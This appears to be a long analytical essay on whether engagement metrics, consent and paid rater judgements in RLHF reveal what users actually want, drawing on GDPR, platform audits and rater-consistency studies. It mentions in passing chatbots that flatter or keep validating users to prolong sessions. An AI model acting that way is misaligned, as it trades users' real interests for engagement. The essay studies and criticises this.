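Suppose a change in a chatbot's tone affects three people, with invented stakes of 6, 3 and 1. The first relies on the chatbot every night, and the other two use it occasionally. If only the occasional users consent, two thirds of the people have agreed, but they hold only 40% of the stakes, so the change fails even at a threshold of one half. A usage log could show all three as active without providing any of the values of c.

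The formula doesn't settle who counts as affected or how to measure a stake, and requiring unanimity would let one user block any change to a model that millions share. Farzulla's simulations also include no observed acts of authorisation. Farzulla reports that a separate formula for predicting friction did worse than a model that treated the components independently. The distinction between control and consent doesn't depend on either formula, and is the most useful part of the paper for judging engagement data.

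### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) writes several of the philosophical conditions for consent into law. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Its preamble adds that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't qualify. Continued use alone therefore looks too weak to count as consent. A thumbs-up is an affirmative action, but it indicates what a user thinks of an answer, not that she agrees to a use of her data.

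Under Article 7, a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented. Any written request for consent must be in plain language and distinct from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether the consent was free must consider whether the company made its service conditional on data processing that the service didn't need. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so it doesn't by itself undo a model that the company has already trained.

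The GDPR also lets companies process personal data without consent, for example to pursue "legitimate interests" that the person's own interests and rights do not override. A developer might therefore lawfully train on conversations without consent in either of Faden and Beauchamp's senses, but it shouldn't then describe its users as having agreed.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples include giving one option more prominence, asking again after someone has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Consent under the GDPR depends on whether a particular person agreed to a particular use, whereas a regulator can find that a design breaches Article 25 without examining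 what any particular user agreed to. But Article 25 doesn't apply to practices the GDPR already covers, and it applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so a private chat with an assistant may fall outside it.

### Who gave the raters their role?

A paid rater may have agreed to her work fully understanding its purpose, but she can't consent on behalf of the people who will later use the model. Whether that matters depends on why a developer uses her ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons.

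One role for a rater is *extension*, which means applying the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to decide themselves. The designers can overrule her whenever she gets their view wrong. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When they selected raters, they counted it against applicants if their answers agreed with the researchers' less than 75% of the time.

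Raters can also provide *evidence* about facts, such as whether an answer is true, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category because its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence, but they may still decide for themselves how to act on it.

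In the *authority* model, by contrast, the raters' decision gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they are right. This reason holds even when the designers disagree and have learned nothing new.

Only the authority model needs anything like a mandate, because only in that model does someone settle a question for other people. An assistant who follows instructions doesn't need one, and neither does a witness, whom we believe because she was in a position to know. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has this authority just because a company hired her. A group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions, rather like a small legislature. Even then, the mandate comes mainly from fair selection, since nobody except the designers has consented to the group's authority.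 A consent assembly, in which a representative group deliberates for everyone else, would rest on a similar claim.

Ordinary users' votes, such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot, don't meet Coyne's conditions for authority, because the voters aren't a representative sample and the company decides how to count the votes. The votes can still be evidence of what users prefer, but a developer that says its users chose a chatbot's personality is presenting that evidence as a mandate. Coyne warns that such claims can make designers seem less responsible for harm even though they have kept most of the control.

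### What people do when they know

Telling people that their behaviour is used for training would bring it closer to real consent, but might also change it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, yet people often reject offers they find unfair.

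In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, than the people who were told nothing about training. The two groups treated the fairer offers alike.

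Participants training an AI might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones from it later. A second experiment therefore added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than players who weren't told about the training, and at about the same rate as participants who would face the AI themselves. They gave up some money to teach the AI how to treat strangers, though the amount was small because each participant received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round.

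People can keep behaving differently after they stop training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), which reports five experiments, the same team invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI earlier kept to their new pattern. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), some participants could have profited by teaching an AI to accept low offers, but they still rejected unfair ones. The researchers took this to suggest intuition more than deliberation. The choice alone doesn't show which it was, because someone could also decide after careful thought that fairness is worth more than a few cents.

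The latest study in the series, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), distinguishes agreeing to AI training from being informed about it. Some participants could opt into the training, and some could read how it would use their data. Most opted in, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected unfair offers more often. Because reading was optional, the readers may have differed from the others from the start. In a second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed explanation as a brief one, and it changed their play about as much.

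An opt-in box can therefore collect many agreements from people who then act as if no one had told them anything. Those agreements could satisfy an institution's rules without being autonomous authorisations, and a dataset that includes both informed and uninformed users combines two kinds of choice.

Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a bias in the data, which is fair if the aim is to predict how people normally respond to an offer. But someone who turns down $2 to teach a machine fairness is expressing a view about how machines should behave, and a developer needs to know that view when it decides what its model should do. An uninformed player's choice shows only how she responds to the $2. Informed people can also train a system badly on purpose, as in 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages and Microsoft took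 it offline within 16 hours.

These experiments used one game and very small stakes, so they don't show how a notice beside a thumbs-up button would change ratings. People who object to training can also respond in other ways. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) notes that creators can limit access to their existing works, change what they make next or stop making new works.

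### The case for operational consent

If a chatbot asked for full consent before recording each tap, hardly anyone would use it, and those who did would soon stop reading the requests. Beauchamp and Faden themselves warn that informed consent would be impossible to obtain if it required full disclosure and complete understanding. They also accept that institutions must weigh autonomous choice against efficiency, but they want autonomous choice to remain the benchmark for judging consent rules.

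According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers go further and argue that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent. If investigators explain a study properly and a volunteer neglects to listen, her consent may still be valid. On this view, a developer that offers a short, clear notice has done enough, even if most users skip it. The argument is much weaker when the notice is long and obscure, because users then have no fair opportunity to understand it.

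The need for consent also depends on what the developer does. A baker who notices that rye bread sells out and bakes more of it doesn't need his customers' permission. Counting how many people liked a recipe is not very different. But most people would expect a say if a company kept private conversations, or trained a model in ways that could influence how a lonely user feels about the model.

Defaults are another way to avoid constant questions. EMARKETER, a market research firm, reports that Anthropic began to train on users' conversations unless they opted out, and notes that some may feel misled if they accept the new terms without realising how long the company will store their data. In favour of the change, it says that models may stagnate without fresh conversations. Defenders of opt-out rules argue that a default respects people's choices as long as opting out remains easy. Silence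 under such a rule might support a guess that most people would agree if asked, but a guess about their preferences doesn't turn their silence into an authorisation.

The best argument for giving continued use some weight is that if a user knows about the training and can switch in a minute to another chatbot of similar quality, her staying is at least some evidence that she accepts the arrangement. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends a reading of Locke on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent that other evidence can rebut. A developer could likewise presume that users who stay have consented, and count it as evidence against this if the notice was buried or the service was hard to leave. A reasonable compromise would be to ask once for each purpose, make refusal as easy as acceptance, and ask again when the purpose changes.

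Even when users can leave easily, their choice to stay or go reveals little about their view of any one part of the product, because they are responding to the whole. The café owner may keep her chatbot because it is good at spreadsheets, while disliking both its praise and the use of her conversations for training. If she can refuse the training only by giving up the chatbot, her continued use is poor evidence that she agreed to the training.

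## Does time spent on a platform show what users want?

Social media companies have tuned their products to engagement for much longer than chatbot developers have, so most of the evidence about what time spent reveals comes from them. The most developed theory is in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, where Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan compare a platform to a party host. When a guest empties a bowl of potato chips, the well-meaning host assumes she wants more and refills it, but she goes home wishing she had eaten less. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise imagine a platform run solely for its users' benefit that can measure only how long they stay.

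### A model with two selves

They treat each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. A deliberate self, system 2, looks ahead, and they take its preferences to be the person's real ones. A visit to the platform is a series of posts or videos, and four quantities determine how it goes:

- The *value*, v, is what the deliberate self gets from an average item while she still wants to be there.
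- The *span*, q, is the chance after each item that she still wants another.
- The *moreishness*, p, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
- The *outside option*, W, is what she could have got elsewhere in the time one item takes, for example by sleeping.

In the first part of a visit she wants to be there. She sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each gives her v and costs her W. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only after an item that fails to hook her. She sees at least one extra item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, or p/(1 − p) on average. These extra items give her nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two parts together gives

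expected time = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p),

with time counted in items. The deliberate self also decides whether to visit in the first place, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

The term p/(1 − p) adds to the time and subtracts from the benefit. Imagine that the café owner spends her evenings watching videos about running a café, and that the platform can offer her either short lessons or clips of kitchen disasters. She finds both equally valuable at first and wants the same number of each, but the clips are much harder to stop watching. With invented numbers and W set at 1, the two feeds compare like this:

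| Feed | Value (v) | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Expected time | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.25 items | 9.75 |
| Disaster clips | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |

The clips keep her on the platform more than two and a half times as long but do her about a tenth as much good. An A/B test would favour them. Its random assignment would correctly show that the clips caused the longer visits, but the platform would be wrong to conclude that longer visits meant happier users.

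If the platform made the clips slightly more moreish, her visits would lengthen to 15 items and her expected benefit would fall to zero. If the clips were any more moreish than that, she would quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

Time spent can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Raghavan's summary of the model gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video answers her question, while a series of confusing ones keeps her watching until she has pieced the answer together. If p is 0 for both, the clear tutorials might have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, so she would watch 2 items and get a benefit of 4. If the confusing ones had a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.8, she would watch 5 items and get a benefit of only 2.5. Kleinberg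 and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can serve users worse than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value.

### When time and benefit go together

It follows that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. In that case people stay longer mainly because they want to. The paper puts a limit on how much a user can lose. If no feed has a moreishness above a, and every feed's value is within b of some common figure v₀, then choosing the feed with the longest visits costs her at most

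2b × T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a),

where T is the expected time on the feed that would serve her best. With a at 0.05, b at 0.1, v₀ at 3 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a benefit of roughly 10. That is a small price for a measure that every user provides for free.

In intermediate cases, moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, and the other numbers stay the same, the benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55. It then falls to 5.5 at p = 0.9, even though time spent increases throughout. A company that had seen satisfaction and engagement rise together in early tests could easily keep making its content more moreish past the point of greatest benefit.

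Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out which kind of content a platform has. The deliberate self decides whether to visit, so a change that lengthens visits but drives some people away is suspicious. A feed is also suspicious if people leave as soon as they are reminded to take a break, because a person who still wanted more would probably carry on. Meta's tests of its social chatbots measured both how regularly and how much people used them, which would allow the first comparison.

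Among other simplifications, the model treats users as unchanging and gives no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. Someone who watches silly videos for an hour after a hard day may later think it was a good hour. Siding with the deliberate self is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said nobody can avoid. It seems reasonable for a person who regrets her evening, but less so for one who doesn't. How often people regret such evenings is an empirical question.

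### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The most direct test asked people about the posts an algorithm had picked for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them. Because the chronological list already reflected whom participants chose to follow, the comparison isolated what the algorithm added.

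The algorithm mainly made timelines angrier. The tweets it chose expressed more anger by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological timelines differed from person to person. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average ranked timeline was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The chosen tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

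Participants gave mixed answers on whether they wanted these tweets. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological list, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site. Judged by time spent, the ranking would therefore have looked like a clear success, even though participants were close to indifferent overall and liked its political tweets less.

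Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person out of the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less partisan, and less angry, sad and anxious than the ones Twitter's ranking chose. The timeline became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline contained much less hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

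The audit can't show what months of either ranking would do, because each person judged tweets from both lists only one to four times within about two weeks. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past them. The third timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked.

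A newer audit by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's ranking with the broader values of 715 American users in September and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition, caring or concern for nature, and checked which posts the algorithm promoted from the accounts each user followed. They compared the values in the promoted posts with those the user claimed to hold, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order of priorities to −1 for the reverse.

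Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with people's stated values (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

People's responses to the posts suggest a reason. The posts they liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so if someone replies to a post she finds appalling, the algorithm may show her more like it. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody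 has yet tested this mechanism causally, and their evidence for it is thin, since it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat engagement as one signal, because a reply can express disapproval where a like expresses approval.

### Using more than one would choose

These audits compare what people do with what they say, and a sceptic can always object that what people say is weak evidence of what they want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song got around this objection in a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults by letting people set limits on their own future screen time. In another part of the experiment, they temporarily paid people to use social media less.

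A person whose impulses and plans agree has no reason to set a limit on her use, because a limit can only stop her from doing something she might later want to do. Yet *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that letting people set limits reduced their use substantially. Setting a limit is also a choice, so even someone who trusts only behaviour has to take it into account. Bernheim and Rangel would give extra weight to similar advance commitments when judging repeated drug use.

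People continued to use social media less after the payments had stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The researchers also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own problems with self-control. This weakens one of the checks that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. If using an app today makes a person want it tomorrow, and she didn't foresee that, her return isn't simply a fresh, deliberate decision that the app is worth her time.

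Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They did not observe this figure directly, and a different model of habits and temptation might give a different one. Self-control problems don't explain the other 69%, so on this evidence, treating all use as addiction would be a bigger error than treating all of it as wanted.

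### Preferring that a platform did not exist

A user who sets limits on her own screen time has conflicting desires about how to spend it. A user can also be certain that she wants to open an app each day and still wish that no one had invented it. If all her friends make their plans on Instagram, she may stay because she would miss those plans if she left.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Economists normally measure what a product is worth to someone by how much she would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. That amount includes compensation for being left out, a harm the product itself creates. In an invented example, a student would want $50 to leave Instagram by herself, but would pay $20 for everyone at her college, including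 her, to leave together. By the usual measure, Instagram is worth $50 to her, although she would be better off if everyone left.

The researchers ran experiments in which students' answers had real financial consequences. On the standard measure, both platforms made students better off. When the researchers also counted the effects on non-users, both platforms made students worse off. Large shares of each platform's active users preferred that it did not exist. College students may depend on these apps more than other people, so the result may not hold for older users or a less social product.

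In the earlier model, such a platform lowers W, the value of the outside option. If a feed has a value of 3, a span of 0.8 and no moreishness, and an evening away from it is worth 2 per item, a user's expected benefit from visiting is 5. Once her friends have moved onto the platform and an evening away is worth only 1, the benefit doubles to 10, though the feed has not improved. She would also need more money to give it up. Reflection would not change this, because using the app is her best choice given what everyone else does. Lehtinen raised the same problem about games, in which a player chooses her own move but not the overall outcome.

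### The case for ranking by engagement

Platforms have to rank far more posts than any user can read. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), about 42 million people use X each day and produce around 400 million posts, of which a user reads a few hundred. An aim such as keeping people entertained doesn't tell the company which post to show one person at one moment, so it needs something it can measure for every post and every user, such as clicks or viewing time rather than survey answers.

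Collecting opinions is expensive by comparison, as the Twitter audit shows. Milli and colleagues paid $10 for about half an hour of answers and discarded the responses of people who failed attention checks. People agreed to take part on 2,504 occasions, which yielded 1,730 usable sets of answers. The researchers had hoped for 2,000 but ran out of money. A platform that doesn't pay users to answer will hear mostly from those who like surveys or are annoyed enough to respond.

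Engagement also predicts some kinds of satisfaction. Twitter's users rated the ranked tweets a little higher overall, and the posts that X's users liked and reposted fit their values. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the calculus tutorial with the most views might simply be the best one. In the published version of their study, Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. If so, a company that wants to keep its users over the long run already has some reason to show them what they say they like.

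Critics have sometimes blamed algorithms for showing users content they were already looking for. Studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that viewers of extreme political channels on YouTube often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, so many of them may have been seeking those channels out. Many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to these channels step by step.

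Stated preferences can mislead as well. Economists have usually trusted them less than behaviour, because they may fail to predict what people do and because people tend to give the answer they think a researcher hopes for. Stated preferences can also be aspirational. Kleinberg and colleagues mention research on film rental, in which people feel they should watch documentaries but want to watch action films, and the balance depends on whether the film comes by post or starts at once. They favour the preference for documentaries. A defender of engagement could answer that someone who orders documentaries and never watches them has revealed more about the person she would like to be than about what she wants to watch.

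Ranking by stated preference doesn't reliably produce a fairer or calmer feed either. In the Twitter audit, it filtered out political opponents. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for race and religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. The results may differ because people favour their own race impulsively but their own party deliberately.

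These are good reasons to use engagement data, but they support a narrower conclusion than platforms usually draw from it. If someone keeps coming back to a feed, it probably beats her alternatives at that moment, given where her friends are and what she is used to. Viewing time alone doesn't show whether a change that makes her stay longer has improved the feed for her.

### Can users correct the algorithm themselves?

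Defenders of engagement ranking can also point out that users train the algorithm. Someone who doesn't want disaster clips can skip them, and the platform will learn to show fewer. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much foresight users would need to do this.

In Shirali's model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. The platform has tempting items and rewarding ones, and aims to maximize viewing time. All users stay longer with tempting items, but some get more out of rewarding ones. The algorithm first estimates a user's type from how common each type is, then revises the estimate as she opens or refuses items. If users who get more out of rewarding items are common enough, the algorithm learns to offer them those items from the start. If they are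 rare, such a user has to reveal her type by refusing tempting items that she would have enjoyed somewhat.

Call her reward from a tempting item r_a and her reward from a rewarding one r_b. She can accept r_a at every step, or take nothing now and get r_b at every later step. Refusing is worthwhile only if

H > r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where H is her horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that she takes into account. If the two rewards are 10 and 5, she needs to look more than 2 steps ahead. If they are 10 and 9, she needs to look more than 10 ahead, because each refusal costs her nearly as much as a later success will bring. So the algorithm is hardest to correct when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative.

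A user who plans less far ahead opens every tempting item. Her record then looks the same as that of someone who loves this content, even though she would prefer the other kind. Allcott and colleagues found that people overlook how habits form and underestimate their own lack of self-control, so most users probably don't plan their refusals this carefully.

Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest makes it easier for a user to steer the platform, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The button lets her object to tempting items and still open some of them, whereas otherwise she can object to an item only by giving it up. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 8, pressing the button carries a penalty of 1, and rewarding items hold her attention half as long as tempting ones. The number of steps she must plan ahead then falls from 5 to 3.5. This only works if the platform responds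 to the button, as Shirali assumes it does.

The result is purely mathematical, and Shirali's model leaves out the people who make the content and would adapt to whatever the algorithm rewarded. Shirali also applies the result to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating its user may prolong the conversation while delaying her progress, and an engineer who wants a quick answer is worse off with a chatbot that benefits from long sessions. In all these cases, Shirali assumes the user knows what each kind of content is worth to her. The café owner doesn't know this, because she hasn't noticed that the rent is missing from her budget, so she has no reason to start refusing the praise.

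## Do paid raters report preferences they hold?

A paid rater's choice between two answers ought to be more deliberate than a viewer's choices while scrolling, because she has time to read both answers and earns the same fee whichever she picks. But she has to choose even if she has no opinion, and that choice looks the same in the log as any other.

In the ICML position paper *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have neglected this possibility. Developers who use RLHF assume that every rater has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' responses gives the right result when they disagree. Other researchers have criticised the third assumption because raters may disagree due to different values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If some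 responses aren't preferences at all, researchers need to address that before they debate how to average them.

### Answers without opinions

People will answer survey questions on which they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on many policy issues, many respondents' answers had almost no correlation with the answers they gave at another time. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. People seem to give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change greatly when "don't know" is an option.

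Raters often can't report a tie. Lambert reproduces two answers with very similar content that he once had to choose between while using ChatGPT. A rater who sees such a pair on a scale without ties has to rate one above the other.

In other cases people do form a preference, but only while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no finished ranking to report and put together a *constructed preference* from whatever seems relevant at the time. In experiments, people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected one a higher number. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. A rater comparing two answers about the café might pick the warm one if she thinks of a friend who needed encouragement, or the candid one if she thinks of her uncle's failed restaurant.

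A preference formed on the spot can still be a rater's own. Few people had a view on how chatbots should discuss celebrities before anyone asked them, and a rater who thinks about it for a minute may reach a view she would defend. The problem for training is that an irrelevant change, such as different wording, might have led her to the opposite view.

Ghafouri and colleagues add two more kinds of response. A *measurement artefact* comes from the task itself, such as when a rater misreads an answer or misunderstands the scale. A *genuine preference* stays the same over time and across wordings, predicts what the rater does, and fits with her related views. These criteria don't include whether she would endorse the preference when informed, so a rater who overlooked the café's rent every time could still meet them.

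Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's hidden preference between two answers as 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means she has none. Her recorded response is always 1 or 0. A single response can't show which of the three states produced it, so the researchers look for people who answered the same question more than once.

### Raters who agree with themselves

Repeating a question doesn't reveal whether raters interpret it the same way. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The first prefers the candid answer about the café, and the second prefers the flattering one. If a developer shows them the same pair a month later, both will repeat their choices and pass the consistency check, because each is reporting a real preference.

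The raters might agree about what a nervous café owner needs and differ only about what the word means. A developer who sees them disagree may mistake this for a difference in values and train a personalised model for each. To tell which it is, the developer could check whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters, as designers of psychological tests do, or ask raters how they understood the question.

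Definitions still leave raters to interpret phrases like "assists the user". Long instructions narrow the range of interpretations, but only by replacing the rater's standard with the developer's. That hardly matters if the developer uses raters to extend its own judgement, in Coyne's sense, but it matters if the developer then claims that people prefer its model.

### What the repeated ratings show

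Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), American raters scored how harmful various requests to an AI were.

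Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person scored them at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both counts include differences that a sensible rater might well make. In 135 of the 136 PRISM cases the prompts were identical, but the answers were identical in only 65, so in the others the rater may have liked one answer better. The PluriHarms figure comes from about 100 people rating seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed in substance. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked which personal details it keeps about its pupils. Ghafouri and colleagues think the second should score higher, and in their appendix they count a rater as consistent if she scores it more than 15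 points above the first. Roughly 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings were consistent in this sense. Once they took the content of the prompts into account, 78 of the 673 ratings (11.6%) remained inconsistent. In 47 of these, a rater's scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and in the other 31 she scored the milder prompt as clearly worse.

In the most extreme case, one rater scored two versions of a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, giving 100 to the one that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone could reasonably think one of these was slightly worse, but it is hard to see how anyone could think it was 100 points worse.

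The cleanest PRISM evidence is 44 pairs of scores in which the same person rated the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into their four kinds.

| Kind of response | Example | Scores from one rater | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
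| Measurement artefact | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer agreeing with the user that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 57% figure covers only the 44 pairs in which people contradicted themselves. It leaves out everyone who scored a repeated answer the same way, so it doesn't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also relied on judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues called a response a non-attitude largely when they could think of no plausible preference behind it, so it isn't surprising that all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that group. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

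Some of these pairs may not show a change over time either. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at every turn, and a model can easily produce the same short answer twice. One participant thanked a chatbot for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing. She is unlikely to have had that exact exchange in two separate conversations, so she probably saw both copies at once and lowered one slider to break the tie or mark the duplicate. The difference would then be an artefact of the task. Duplicates within a turn can't explain all three scores for the reply to "Hello", because no turn showed more than two answers from one model.

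Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the results, because PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters judged clear cases sensibly. But people can pass those checks and still get tired. PRISM participants scored an average of about 46 answers each in a 70-minute session that included a survey.

### Two very different rates of inconsistency

In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, almost three times the 19.9% for all pairs together. The figures differ because they come from different sets of pairs, not because the raters who contributed the most pairs were unusually consistent, which can also put a median above a pooled rate.

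The 19.9% figure is based on 683 pairs from about 388 people. The appendix uses a much wider selection of 43,933 pairs from almost 1,400 people. Of these pairs, 24,138 (54.9%) were inconsistent. The median rate per rater was similar, at 56.4%.

The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that raters are less stable than the lower one suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues describe matching items by the similarity of their prompts, and PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt. If the wider selection includes those answers, many of its "inconsistencies" are people preferring one model's answer to another's, as they were asked to do. The rate also depends on how large a gap counts as inconsistent. In a slightly larger PRISM pool, it falls from 54% to 21% when the threshold changes from 15 points to twice the standard deviation of that rater's own differences.

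All these figures concern scores, whereas developers usually train reward models on comparisons. A participant in a good mood might score two answers 80 and 60, then score them 60 and 40 that evening. Both scores fell by 20 points, but she still prefers the same answer. The PRISM team acknowledged that a slider adds noise to each person's scores. PluriHarms is even less like RLHF, because its raters never compared answers.

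A follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, comes closer to testing comparisons. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four models without knowing which was which. Each participant ranked the models and also scored them. The two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Almost a third of the time, a person's favourite depended on how the researchers asked.

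These judgements agreed much less with behaviour. Participants said they preferred the model they spoke to first, or wrote most to, only about 30–39% of the time. People's general wishes seem steadier. When the researchers showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with an old answer is easier than giving it again unprompted.

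### Inconsistent raters and harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, so averaging across raters doesn't cancel out their effect. To measure consistency for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variation in the rater's scores within the theme by the variation across random sets of prompts. A ratio of 1 means that the rater was no more consistent within a theme than across unrelated prompts.

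Rater inconsistency affects labels when few people rate each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they instead report 17 flipped prompts with only the more consistent half of raters and 11 with only the less consistent half, without explaining how the percentage follows from these counts.

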